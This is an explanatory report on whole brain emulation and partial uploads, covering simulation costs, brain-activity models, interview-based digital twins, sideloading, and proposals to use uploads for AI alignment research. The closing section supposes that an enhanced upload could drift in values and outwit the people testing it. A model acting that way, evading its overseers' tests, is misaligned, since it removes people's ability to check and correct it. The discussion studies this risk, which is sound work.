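Brain signals are also hard to send efficiently over a computer network. Network links work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, but the average message in Feng and colleagues' simulation was 357 bytes, and each process had to send messages to about 19,000 others on average. They sped up the simulation by bundling messages that were heading the same way. They also used the delays in real nerve fibres. On average, a spike didn't have to take effect until 76 steps after it was sent, so the program could send many spikes early,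 while the processors were busy with other work.

An emulation could use the same technique, especially if programmers put neighbouring neurons on the same chip. A limit of a few times real time is therefore an estimate for current chips and networks, and better designs might raise it. But some spikes in the simulation had to arrive by the next step, and such spikes would still limit an emulation's speed.

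### The largest simulations so far

Most very large brain simulations have run far slower than real time. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a run with 65 billion neurons on IBM's Blue Gene/Q supercomputer. The Fudan University simulation of 2024, which had as many neurons as a human brain but mostly guessed wiring, ran several times faster than that. Lu, Du and colleagues, who built it, found in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) that the slowdown was 65-fold at 7 spikes a second per neuron and 119-fold at 30.

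| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Gene/Q run | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 388-fold |
| Lu and colleagues, 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65- to 119-fold |
| Golosio and colleagues, part of a monkey's cortex, 32 GPUs | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | 15-fold |

At a 65-fold slowdown, an emulation would take more than two months to live through one day. The Fudan model was also much simpler than the detailed scenario, because it used integrate-and-fire neurons, updated them only 1,000 times per simulated second, and left out learning and the delays between neurons. The longer time steps alone caused errors of about 5% in the neurons' voltages after one simulated second, and Lu and colleagues note that the errors tend to grow in longer runs.

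The largest run so far, by Feng and colleagues, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes, each with two processors. They reported how efficiently the program used the machine, but not how its speed compared with real time. The model's synapses are random and never change, so instead of storing them, the program can regenerate them from a formula whenever a neuron fires. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. An upload would have to store its synapses, because a person's synapses are not random and change as the person learns.

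Simulations with more detailed neurons have so far been of much smaller brains. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of a mouse's cortex with 9 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. The model ran on Japan's Fugaku, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and had about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain.

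### What an hour of emulation would cost

If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, an emulation running on 37,500 to 62,500 of them would cost $75,000 to $125,000 an hour. A senior professional might cost $200 an hour. Running the emulation at five times real time on the same chips would cut its cost to between $15,000 and $25,000 per hour of work. An emulation compressed onto 10,000 chips and running at that speed would still cost $4,000 per hour of work, 20 times as much as the professional.

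AI models are far cheaper still. If a model costs 10 to 30 dollars per million tokens (short pieces of text), a 2,000-word memo of about 3,000 tokens would cost 3 to 9 cents. Even if the model wrote a hundred times as much in drafts and reasoning, the memo would cost less than 10 dollars. An emulated person running in real time who took three hours to write it would cost more than 200,000 dollars.

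Cheaper chips would make emulations more affordable, but they would make AI models cheaper too. At current prices, anyone hoping to use uploads for AI safety could afford very few of them. xAI's Colossus data centre could have run one or two with its original 100,000 H100s.

### What distillation might save

Distillation means training a smaller network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. AI companies use it to make versions of their models that need less computing power to run, and engineers could in principle do the same with an emulation.

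In a report published by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, Joseph Carlsmith considered how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One estimated the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms, and another scaled up from the computing power that existing software uses to do the job of one part of the brain. His central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which 15 H100s could supply, is 14,000 times lower than the figure for the detailed scenario. But his estimate is for a system with human abilities, which doesn't have to behave like any particular person.

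How well distillation works would depend on the data available to train the smaller network. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, engineers could train a separate network to imitate each one, using the signals that go in and out. A single second of emulation would then provide billions of spikes as training data. If engineers could use only outward behaviour, such as speech, they would get a few words a second and need far longer to collect enough data.

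Short stretches of behaviour would be the easiest to distil. Engineers could start the emulation from the same saved state each time, give it a different sight or question, and record the next ten seconds. A hundred thousand of these runs would add up to 278 hours and, at 80,000 dollars an hour, cost about 22 million dollars. Several computers could share the work.

A network trained this way might answer questions much as the person would, but it would have learned very little about how the person's memories and opinions change over the years. To learn that, it would need examples of the emulation living for years. Simulating one year in real time would cost about 700 million dollars and provide a single example. At five times real time, it would cost 140 million dollars and still take 73 days. Extra computers could produce more examples but couldn't finish any one of them sooner. Making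 someone live through years of experience to provide training data would also be ethically troubling.

A distilled copy could also drift away from the emulation over time, just as an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules could drift away from the original person. Checking directly whether the copy still resembled the emulation after ten years would take a lot of computing power, because the emulation would have to be run for ten years too.

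## Partial uploads learned from brain recordings, words and choices

Engineers can train a partial upload directly on recordings of neurons, brain scans, or records of what a person has said and done. Unlike distillation, this doesn't require a finished emulation. Existing models differ mainly in how much detail they copy.

| What the model copies | Data that go in | How researchers build it | What comes out |
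|---|---|---|---|
| Some brain regions | Recordings of thousands of single neurons in animals watching videos | Train a network until its predictions match the recordings | Activity of each neuron |
| Coarse activity across the brain | Scans of people watching films or listening to stories | Train a network on top of existing AI models of images, sound and text | Activity of patches of cortex a few millimetres wide |
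| Words and decisions | Interviews, surveys, diaries, choices in experiments | Put the data in a language model's prompt, or train the model further on them | Answers, choices and conversation |

### Part of a mouse's brain

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, modelled the visual cortex of mice. They showed videos to 14 awake mice and recorded about 135,000 neurons. They trained a network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice.

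The network has four parts. One uses eye tracking to work out what image reached the mouse's eye. Another accounts for how fast the mouse was running and how wide its pupils were, because both affect activity in the visual cortex. The largest part, the core, combines this information into a set of visual features. The last part predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of those features at the spot in the scene the neuron responds to.

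To model a new mouse, the researchers kept the core fixed and fitted only the other three parts. They scored each neuron by the correlation between its predicted and recorded activity, divided by the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allows, so a perfect model would score 1. With less than 30 minutes of recordings from each new mouse, the median neuron scored above 0.65. A network trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour of recordings to do as well. A score of 0.65 means the model accounts for roughly 42% (0.65²) of the variation that a perfect model could predict.

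The model also predicted responses to moving dots, drifting patterns and still photographs, although it was trained only on natural videos. Wang and colleagues fitted it to recordings from a mouse whose brain tissue other researchers later sliced and mapped, so experimenters can keep testing the model after the tissue is gone. The model could also help to distinguish types of neuron that anatomists had defined by shape, and to predict which neurons connect. A human upload would need this kind of link between recordings and anatomy to fill in what the scan leaves out.

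But the model is not an emulation of the visual cortex, because its neurons don't influence one another. The model computes each neuron's activity from the core, so deleting half of the neurons would leave the rest unchanged, which would not happen in a real cortex. The model also takes the mouse's running as an input and does not generate it.

### Predicting human brain scans

Recording so many single neurons in a healthy person would require opening the skull, so researchers use functional MRI (fMRI) instead. It tracks changes in blood oxygen, which rises where neurons have been active. The signal peaks about five seconds after the event, and it is coarse. A measurement covering a cube of cortex 2 millimetres across would include about 130,000 neurons, based on the density of about 16,000 per cubic millimetre in the fragment of human cortex described earlier.

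The largest such model is Meta's TRIBE v2, presented in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026). D'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues built and tested it with more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people. Existing AI models first convert a film's pictures, sound and words into lists of numbers, and TRIBE v2 learns to predict from these the activity at about 20,000 points on the cortex.

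TRIBE v2 predicts the average person better than it predicts any individual. In the dataset with the clearest signal, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the average response of people it had not trained on. The median participant's own scan had only about half that correlation with the average, because one person's scan is noisy. To model individuals, the researchers trained TRIBE v2 a little further on up to an hour of each new person's data. This made it two to four times as accurate as a simple linear model trained from scratch on the same person.

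In simulated experiments, TRIBE v2 also correctly located the regions that respond to faces, places, bodies and written words. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) pointed out that the original tests did not cover some better-established facts, such as the orderly map of the visual field in the early visual cortex. The model may lack this map, because it works from visual features averaged over the whole picture.

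In *RABBiT*, Moussa and Toneva (2026) took an existing speech-recognition network and trained it further on brain scans of six people watching the sitcom *Friends*, a step called brain-tuning. The resulting model predicted the average brain response of 324 other people listening to stories better than TRIBE v2 did, although it is about 80 times smaller. Without brain-tuning, its accuracy fell to about 60% of the full model's.

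RABBiT is interesting for uploading because it separates what people have in common from what is individual. For each brain region, the predicted response is

ŷ = π(z)Φ + ρ(z)Δ

Here z is the network's summary of the speech, Φ is a set of 100 response patterns that listeners share, and Δ is a set of 15 patterns that describe how individuals differ from the shared ones. The functions π and ρ set how strongly each pattern applies at a given moment. To adapt the model to a new listener, Moussa and Toneva adjusted only ρ, which meant fitting about 115,000 numbers, compared with about 200 million for a conventional model fitted to one person. Five minutes of scanning was enough to improve on the generic prediction, and the gains were largest in the higher language regions, where people differ most.

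Ten minutes of scanning can therefore personalise a model of how someone's brain responds to speech. But the model predicts only a pattern of blood flow, not the listener's opinion of the story, what they will remember or what they would say about it.

### Plans for low-resolution uploads

Some AI researchers have proposed going much further by training a very large network to predict a person's next moment of brain activity, as a language model predicts the next word. The data might come from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head and is much faster than fMRI. If the network learned enough, it might share the person's preferences or be able to do their work. Supporters call this a low-resolution upload, and note that networks have already reconstructed images and speech from such recordings. One critic replied that people don't have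 well-defined preferences that engineers could extract from a network, and that the attempt would produce a distorted substitute.

There is also far too little data. The four people who contributed the most training data to TRIBE v2 each spent about 67 hours in a scanner. At one image every 1.5 seconds, that is about 160,000 images per person, while language models learn from trillions of words. TRIBE v2's accuracy was still rising as its makers added data, but only logarithmically, so each equal gain requires multiplying the data by the same factor. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap that considers tuning AI on brain data, concluded that some of the most promising ideas are infeasible today for lack of data and tools.

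The writer Gwern Branwen has the most developed plan for coping with this shortage, *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*. It starts from the observation that brain data come in pieces that don't fit together. Single-neuron recordings come from one mouse, whole-brain electrical activity from another, and the brain slices for mapping the connectome from a third. Some regions have hardly any data from any animal.

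Branwen proposes a network that takes the region and the individual as inputs, so that it can learn each region separately but share what it learns between brains. The regional models pass signals to one another. They are trained both to reproduce the detailed data from their own region and to jointly match whole-brain measurements, such as fMRI or personality test results. The whole-brain measurements would help determine the connections that nobody has scanned. As better simulations of a region became available, engineers could swap them in for the learned version.

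To upload a particular person, engineers would train this model on as many brains as possible, then adapt it to that person by scanning only the brain regions that most distinguish them. Branwen argues that this might not take much scanning, because people have nearly the same genes and learn about the same world.

RABBiT gives this idea some support, since a small correction to a shared model captured a good deal of individual variation in averages over many thousands of neurons. But nobody has shown that the synapses storing one person's memories also differ only slightly from a common pattern. Branwen also admits to "furiously handwaving" over how to train the regions on whole-brain measurements, and nobody has built the system.

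### Digital twins from interviews and surveys

Words are much easier to collect than brain scans. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, made digital twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about topics ranging from their childhood to their views on social issues. The researchers put each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would.

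*Twin-2K-500* (2025) tested its twins on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. It reports that the original twins matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. In a revised version of the study, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, and always choosing the most common answer would have matched 59.3% of their responses. A twin that gave the most common answer for everybody would therefore score about 75% on the scale that gave the original twins 85%.

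A fairer measure is how far the twins get from the match rate of always giving the most common answer towards the person's own consistency. In the revised study, twins based on interviews matched 69.4% of answers, which is halfway. Twins based on interviews and other survey answers matched 72.8%, or two-thirds of the way. Twins given only a few demographic facts, such as age, race and politics, matched 60.4%, barely more than the most common answer did.

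Park and colleagues removed questions that closely overlapped with the interviews. Even so, the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four more in ten. Cutting 80% of the transcript reduced accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so most of the benefit came from a fairly small amount of information.

The extra information did not help predict participants' choices in five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins were wrong by 0.29 on average. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people who repeated the games differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal people's stated values better than how they act on those values when incentives change.

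### What happened when the questions were new

The *Twin-2K-500* project collected and published 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions, which other researchers can use to check such results. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that its twins' accuracy on questions held back from them was about 72%, which is 88% of the participants' own consistency.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited people from the same group to take part in 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job, and each twin answered the same questions as the person it modeled. The researchers divided the distance between the two answers by the length of the answer scale, and scored accuracy as 1 minus the average result. This score is generous, since random answers scored 0.629 overall, and a twin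 that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83 if the person answered 5.

| Information given to the model | General Social Survey: exact matches | New studies: closeness | New studies: correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing personal | 59.3% (most common answer) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All the data collected | 72.8% | 0.748 | 0.20 |

In the new studies, twins given hundreds of personal answers were no closer to their originals than twins given only a few demographic facts, though they were slightly better at ranking people. For example, if one person rates their lack of control over life at 2 and another at 4, a model with only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while the full twins might answer 3 and 5. The full twins get the order and gap right, but their answers are each off by one point, just like the demographic model's.

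The two studies used different measures, so some of the difference between their results is hard to interpret. A better language model does not seem to explain much of it, because Peng and colleagues also tried several newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any setup was 0.23. A more likely reason is that the questions in the General Social Survey resemble the questions that the twins' information was based on.

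### Group averages

Simulated people are more useful in groups, because errors about individuals partly cancel out, but some of the twins' errors don't cancel. In the 19 new studies, the twins' average answer differed from the real average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculated that this is about as accurate as asking ten people. In Park and colleagues' revised study, the gap was 0.31 for simulations based on demographics and 0.16 for the best-informed ones. By the same reasoning, the best-informed simulations are about as accurate as asking 40 people.

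The twins were also too similar to one another. Even the best-informed ones in the revised study varied only 87% as much as the real participants. They mostly got the relative sizes of the effects in five published experiments right, but they exaggerated those effects by a factor of about five, so a researcher who used them to plan an experiment would recruit too few people.

A model can predict a population without copying anyone in it. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that uses no interviews or individual records and can run on a laptop. On the kinds of opinion survey it saw in training, it correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84% of the time. Accurate predictions of polls are therefore weak evidence that a system contains models of individuals.

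### Centaur

Centaur is a general model of human choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They left the original model unchanged and added new adjustable values equal to 0.15% of its size. Training took about five days on one chip.

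The researchers tested Centaur on people whose data they had left out of its training. Centaur gave a typical probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for psychologists' specialised models. These percentages are converted from the reported scores. Centaur also predicted choices in some kinds of experiment that were absent from its training, such as tests of logical reasoning.

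When Centaur simulated experiments by itself, it reproduced the variety in a population. In one task, some people learn by repeating whatever was rewarded and others by planning ahead, and Centaur's simulated players included both types and mixtures of the two. But these players were not based on particular people. When Peng and colleagues used Centaur to build twins of real individuals, it did worse than an ordinary GPT model, perhaps because Llama, the model Centaur is built on, is weaker.

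*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), which used a dataset 3.5 times larger than Centaur's, found that the training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant makes it less like people. Adding information about a participant to the prompt did not improve predictions of that participant's behaviour. The most capable assistants may therefore be a poor basis for copying people, although Park's results show that they can still predict attitudes well.

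Binz and colleagues regard Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions this, since a system can match human choices without working as people do. Binz and colleagues also showed that brain activity is easier to predict from Centaur's internal states than from Llama's. This is better evidence that Centaur works as people do than matching choices alone, but many different networks can predict brain activity fairly well.

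### Avatars and sideloading

A model of a person can also control a character. In the best-known early example, *Generative Agents* (2023), 25 characters run by a language model lived in a virtual town, Smallville. Each kept a record of its experiences, reflected on them and made plans. The researchers told one character that it wanted to be mayor and another that it wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party, then tracked how the news spread. Over two days, the share of possible pairs of characters who knew each other rose from 17% to 74%. The characters were invented, so the experiment tested only whether they were believable.

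Other people have tried to make characters out of themselves or their friends. In *Sideloading*, Turchin and Sitelew (2024) use the title word to mean building a model of a living person and improving it through that person's corrections. The word comes from a novel by Greg Egan. Alexey Turchin, a Russian writer on life extension, built such a model of himself.

He wrote a list of facts about himself for the language model's prompt and put the most predictive ones first, since they affect almost everything a person does. A separate file held memories he recalls only occasionally, and another held samples of his messages, for style. He then talked to the model and added rules to correct its mistakes, such as telling it to be less rude. By the summer of 2024 the main facts came to about 300,000 tokens and the memories, mostly from 15 years of diaries, to about 800,000.

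The model still produced false statements, including that Turchin had been thinking about the dangers of AI since the 1990s. Supporters of a related idea would record years of video from a wearable camera, but Turchin considers most video a poor use of space because a short description would hold nearly as much information.

In early 2026, friends of a Russian scientist who had died in 2022 built a sideload of him with his mother's help, using about 4,000 pages of messages, articles and memories. Before each reply, the software takes about 25 steps to choose the character's mood, thoughts, physical sensations and location. One language model plans the reply, a second writes it, and the first edits it. The character lives in a virtual garden with a cat, writes articles and starts new activities without being asked. The sideload costs a little over 100 dollars a month to run.

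This embodiment is very different from the simulated fly's. The garden consists of descriptions and generated pictures. A weighted random draw decides when the character feels an ache, and a rule stops the same ache from returning too soon. As with Eon's fly, hand-written rules produce much of the lifelike behaviour. A close friend thought the sideload captured the man's style, slang and interests very well, but others reacted badly to it. It often forgets things, keeps returning to his unfinished doctorate and has to be corrected by hand every day. Nobody has tested whether people who knew him could tell its messages from his.

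### Can enough data about behaviour determine a mind?

Supporters of sideloading expect that all the methods would eventually lead to models that behave alike. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, provides a useful way to examine this, by describing a person with two rules:

o(t) ~ P(· | σ(t), c(t))

σ(t+1) ~ K(· | σ(t), c(t), x(t))

Here o is what the person does, σ is their internal state, c is the situation and x is any event with lasting consequences for them. The rule P gives the probability of each action, and K describes how the person changes by giving the probability of each new internal state.

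A two-hour interview provides many examples of P but hardly any of K, because the person barely changes in two hours. Stories about the past help a little, but they are the person's own account of how they changed. A model can therefore reproduce the person's current opinions but fail to predict how they would respond to ten years of marriage or a religious conversion. Brunet argues that this is why a person's style and attitudes are easy to copy, while the way they develop is hard to copy.

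Different motives can also produce the same behaviour. If one official refuses bribes out of honesty and another out of fear of being caught, their records will be identical until the fearful one is sure that nobody is watching. Similarly, in the networks that learned to see motion with a fly's wiring, different mechanisms could perform the same task. Recording one type of cell was enough to rule out the wrong ones. A few well-chosen measurements of a person's brain might also distinguish between models of that person that years of conversation can't.

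A model's statements about itself are weak evidence of how it will behave. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that giving language models a personality changed what they said about themselves but generally didn't make their behaviour match. A sideload could describe itself as cautious, in exactly the words its original would use, and still take risks.

The quantity of data is another limit. Someone who speaks 15,000 words a day for 80 years says about 440 million words, which would fill less than 3 gigabytes as text. The estimate for storing the synapses of an emulation that can learn was about 5 petabytes, nearly two million times more. Words might still be enough, since many different arrangements of synapses might produce the same person. Branwen thinks the information that makes somebody an individual might amount to a few megabytes of personal history on top of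 what everyone shares. If so, a lifetime of words could contain it in principle. But memories that never came up in conversation would still be missing, as with the model trained on a diary.

In the available tests, twins fell back on the underlying language model when the personal data ran out. The twins' answers in Peng and colleagues' studies were closer to those of the same model with no personal information (an average distance of 0.175) than to those of their originals (0.252). The twins also strongly preferred default options in a well-known published experiment but not in a newly designed one. They had probably learned the published result from their training text, so their preference was not evidence about the people they were copying.

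Park's best twins did better in this respect, agreeing with their originals 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. So more data can make a copy less like the average person, at least on familiar kinds of question. In an unfamiliar situation, a copy made from a language model is still likely to do what the model predicts a typical person would do.

Copies would also drift over time, and even a perfect copy would not stay identical to its original, because the two would have different experiences. Brunet therefore suggests that a copy should match the range of ways in which the person could have developed. This resembles the looser standard that Sandberg and Bostrom suggested for emulations. He proposes to measure success by how well judges can distinguish the copy from the person:

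I = 1 − |2a − 1|

Here a is the share of correct guesses when a judge has to choose between the two. The score is 1 if judges are right half the time and 0 if they are always right. A stranger might be easy to fool in a five-minute chat, but a spouse would be much harder to fool over several years. Brunet notes that existing evidence comes almost entirely from short tests. He also conjectures that a copy that knows it can be reset would eventually behave less like a person, for whom mistakes are permanent.

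### Alignment as gradual uploading

Some AI safety researchers argue that making an AI that wants exactly what a particular person wants may amount to gradually uploading that person. As an assistant that learns somebody's goals by watching them takes on more kinds of work, it has to predict what they would want in more situations, so its model of them has to include more of how they think. Eventually, consulting the model might be much the same as running an emulation of the person. The model would have to include how the person weighs one thing against another, though it could omit details such as how they move their wrist when flossing.

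Nobody has proved that an aligned AI must contain such a model. A person with very simple values, such as a strict utilitarian, might be well served by an AI that knows little else about them. Parents and friends also act for other people's good without emulating them. Supporters of the argument reply that close friends have detailed models of each other, and that their goals never match completely. There may also be general facts about how to turn confused human wishes into consistent ones. An AI could then apply those facts without copying anybody, and an uploaded person might never discover them.

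The argument includes a proposal to build the model by training a new network to predict a person's actions from their surroundings and from recordings of their brain and body. At first, the recordings would be so recent that they almost reveal the choice. Engineers would then gradually supply older recordings, so that the network had to work out more of the decision itself. They would not start from a large language model, because the network might then begin far more capable than the person it imitates.

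The main difficulty is that predicting a person's actions is harder than acting as that person would. Training a network to imitate someone requires knowing the probability it assigned to the action the person took, and estimating that by simulating the person could take many runs. The network might therefore have to become more capable than the person and predict them in ways that don't resemble their thinking, which could fail in new situations. Brain recordings would reduce the problem because, if they nearly determine the next action, one run is enough to predict it.

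The person's surroundings cause a similar problem. If their next sentence depends on an email that hasn't arrived yet, the network has to learn to predict the sender too. Engineers would have to control the training environment so that the network only had to predict the person. They would also need much better recordings, because fMRI is far too coarse and slow to determine what someone will say next.

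## Uploaded people as a safer route to advanced AI

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people want them to pursue. Nobody has solved it for very capable AI, and some researchers have hoped that uploading could get around it. If engineers don't know how to give a machine human values, they could start from a mind that already has them. The argument has four steps:

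1. An upload has human values, because it is a copy of a human.
2. Engineers can make many copies of an upload and run them faster than a brain.
3. Uploads of trusted people could therefore do decades of alignment research in a few years, or engineers could enhance them until they outperformed any other AI.
4. They could do this before other AI becomes dangerous.

The plan fails if the copy's character differs from the original's, if the copies are too few or too slow to make a difference, or if other kinds of AI become advanced first.

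### Dalrymple's plan for uploads before 2040

The best-known plan to develop uploads quickly comes from David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes online as davidad. He presented it in a ten-minute talk in May 2023 and called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discussed it that November in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong with Anders Sandberg, the alignment researcher Lisa Thiergart and a host. The host compared the plan with OpenAI's project at the time to build an automated alignment researcher. An uploaded human might come with a better guarantee of human values than a language model.

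The plan relies on the argument that a scan should record the brain's membranes and synapses, and could ignore most of the rest of the cell, such as chemical marks on its DNA. People react to things in a fraction of a second, so individual neurons must respond faster still. In so short a time, chemicals can't diffuse much further than across a synapse, so the rest of the signalling must be electrical, and voltage differences in the brain exist only across membranes.

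But membranes contain many proteins, including the receptors and ion channels that electron microscopes can't tell apart, and dozens of kinds probably differ enough to matter. One participant put the chance that these proteins would delay the project at about 70%, and the chance that glia would at about 30%. Dalrymple's plan therefore relies on expansion microscopy, with fluorescent labels for many proteins at once. AI would then learn to predict the living tissue's behaviour from the labelled scan.

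The training data would come partly from organoids, small lumps of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. Researchers can record an organoid's activity while it is alive, then slice and scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan reproduces the recordings. Sandberg suggested a cheaper test, the "neural pretty-printer". Programmers would take an artificial network they understand, turn it into simulated neurons and synapses, and make fake scans of the result. If the reconstruction software couldn't recover the original network from perfect fake scans, it would fail on real tissue too.

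The dialogue includes a rough estimate of the cost. A human brain and spinal cord take up about 1,400 cubic centimetres, or 1.9 cubic metres after an elevenfold expansion in every direction. A light-sheet microscope that covers 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second would take about six million years to image that volume. Finishing in ten years would take 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each. The light-sheet combination that Collins and colleagues considered would need 11,000 microscope-years, about 550 times less. The estimate depends almost entirely on how fast a microscope can work at the necessary resolution, which nobody has established.

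X-rays from particle accelerators might bring the cost of imaging down to about $3 billion. X-ray images can distinguish very few labels, though, so this would work only if the mix of proteins at a synapse can be predicted from its shape. Researchers would have to label many samples of tissue to find out whether it can.

Dalrymple has since stopped pursuing uploading. He wrote in a comment under the dialogue that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He stopped partly because he did not think uploading would save the world even if that problem were solved.

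### The Foresight workshops

Dalrymple gave his talk at a two-day workshop in Oxfordshire for about thirty researchers. The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that supports early-stage technology, organised the workshop because many people had come to expect AGI (AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people) much sooner than before, according to its *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). The organisers thought emulation could reduce the danger if AGI was not very close, a concerted effort could speed up emulation a great deal, and that effort did not create new risks or ethical problems.

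The speakers disagreed about how hard uploading would be. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain preservation company, argued that a human upload might be possible within five years and that scanning the brain could take a year and cost less than $100 million. Renaud Jolivet, a neuroscientist, objected that emulation researchers were ignoring glia, which he put at 80% of the cells in the cortex, and that nobody had good models of what glia compute. Barry Bentley reported that in *C. elegans*, synapses connect only about 1% of the pairs of neurons whose activity is correlated. Jacob Cannell, an independent researcher, argued that an emulation would have to cost no more than AGI to be economically viable.

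The workshop's resources were tiny compared with these ambitions. Participants voted for the most promising projects, and the winner, a survey of scanning methods, received $3,000.

A second workshop brought about sixty people to Berkeley in May 2024. Rao (2024) reports in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* that participants compared detailed emulation with several alternatives, including low-fidelity emulations learned from recordings and behaviour, brain implants, and AI with social instincts modelled on ours. They thought detailed emulation would solve alignment outright, because a sufficiently faithful copy of a human would be as friendly to humans as other humans are.

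Low-fidelity emulation looked cheaper and quicker. The participants roughly estimated that emulating a human would take $1 billion to $2 billion and seven years, so they thought it might arrive before AGI. They also warned that recordings would never cover every situation that matters, so the model might behave unpredictably in new ones. The dialogue about Dalrymple's plan had reached a similar conclusion, that a network trained on neural activity would learn more about the causes of behaviour than one trained on words but could still go wrong in circumstances missing from its training. A model built from the brain's physical structure should respond to a new situation as the brain would, because it would use the same mechanisms. There is therefore less reason to expect human values from the partial uploads that researchers could make soonest.

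### Would a slightly wrong copy keep the person's character?

The first human emulations would have errors, and the effects of drugs suggest what small errors could do. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo by the LessWrong user djbinder, notes that common antidepressants alter how people process emotions and that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation. A difference of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects how people think. By contrast, patients who lose a large piece of brain to injury or surgery can often still think and speak.

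Djbinder concludes that the rules for how neurons respond to their inputs from moment to moment are fairly robust, but the rules for how synapses change are quite sensitive to small chemical differences. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would probably be coherent and recognisable but have a different temperament and way of learning, like someone who has been on a drug for years. It might also enter states that no living brain can reach. Djbinder thinks an upload could easily turn out "effectively drunk or insane".

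The comparison is apt in that a drug acts on a whole class of receptors wherever they occur, and a wrong equation for one type of synapse would also apply throughout the emulation. But it doesn't show that small errors would corrupt somebody's values. Millions of people take antidepressants and remain honest and kind, and single amino acid differences are common among healthy people. The evidence suggests that a slightly wrong copy would be a somewhat different human being. That might be acceptable if the copy's job were mathematics, but much less so if it was built because people trusted the original.

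Checking for such changes would be difficult because the original person would be dead. Friends could question the upload, but a slow change in judgement might take months or years to appear. Emulating mice first would reveal gross failures of memory or movement but very little about integrity.

### How much research could the copies do?

Even a faithful upload would be of limited use if it couldn't learn. Commenters on Dalrymple's plan imagined scanning a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad on the way into the exam, then running the emulation with its synapses frozen. The host guessed that it would do about as well as the student. Another commenter agreed that this was possible but thought it proved little, since most of the student's skill came from months of practice beforehand. A frozen copy of the physicist Edward Witten would know a great deal of string theory,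 but it couldn't write papers like his, which require building one new idea on another for months.

Dalrymple thought frozen copies might still be enough if researchers could break hard problems into many short pieces, each simple enough for a worker who remembers nothing of the others, but he was very uncertain whether they could. AI progress since 2023 has also weakened this idea. One commenter argued that GPT-4 could already do the kind of quick thinking that needs no lasting change in the brain, and today's models do far more of it.

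Speed is also a limit, since on current chips an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed, and a century of research would take at least 20 years. Djbinder estimates that the world's AI chips will be equivalent to about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026 and that an emulation needs 20,000 of them. On these estimates, one per cent of the world's supply would run 20 emulated people. At five times human speed they would do the work of about 100 researchers, and hiring 100 researchers would be far cheaper.

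Commenters on the dialogue disagreed about whether even a century would be enough. One guessed that ordinary alignment researchers, given a hundred years, would settle on a plausible solution that didn't work, and everyone would die. Others thought a hundred years should be enough if the problem has a solution. A more sceptical commenter said that governments and companies haven't adopted the fully effective safety strategy that already exists, which is not to build dangerous AI, so they might also ignore the uploads' discoveries.

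### Enhancing an upload

Some supporters therefore put more hope in making uploads smarter than in making them faster. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes the research out of concern that partial results would help other AI first, but accepts that a finished upload could enhance itself and be useful. Software is easier to alter than tissue. Engineers could save a copy before each change, test the altered version for a while, and restore the copy if the person had changed for the worse.

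Djbinder objects that substantially raising somebody's intelligence is a much bigger intervention than giving them a pill, and that it would be hard to tell what else had changed. Telling might even be harder than with an artificial network, whose designers choose the architecture. Saved copies would help with sudden changes, but a gradual change in values would be easy to miss, particularly if the enhanced person could outwit the people testing them. An enhanced upload therefore raises much the same question as any other superintelligence, although it would have a better starting point.

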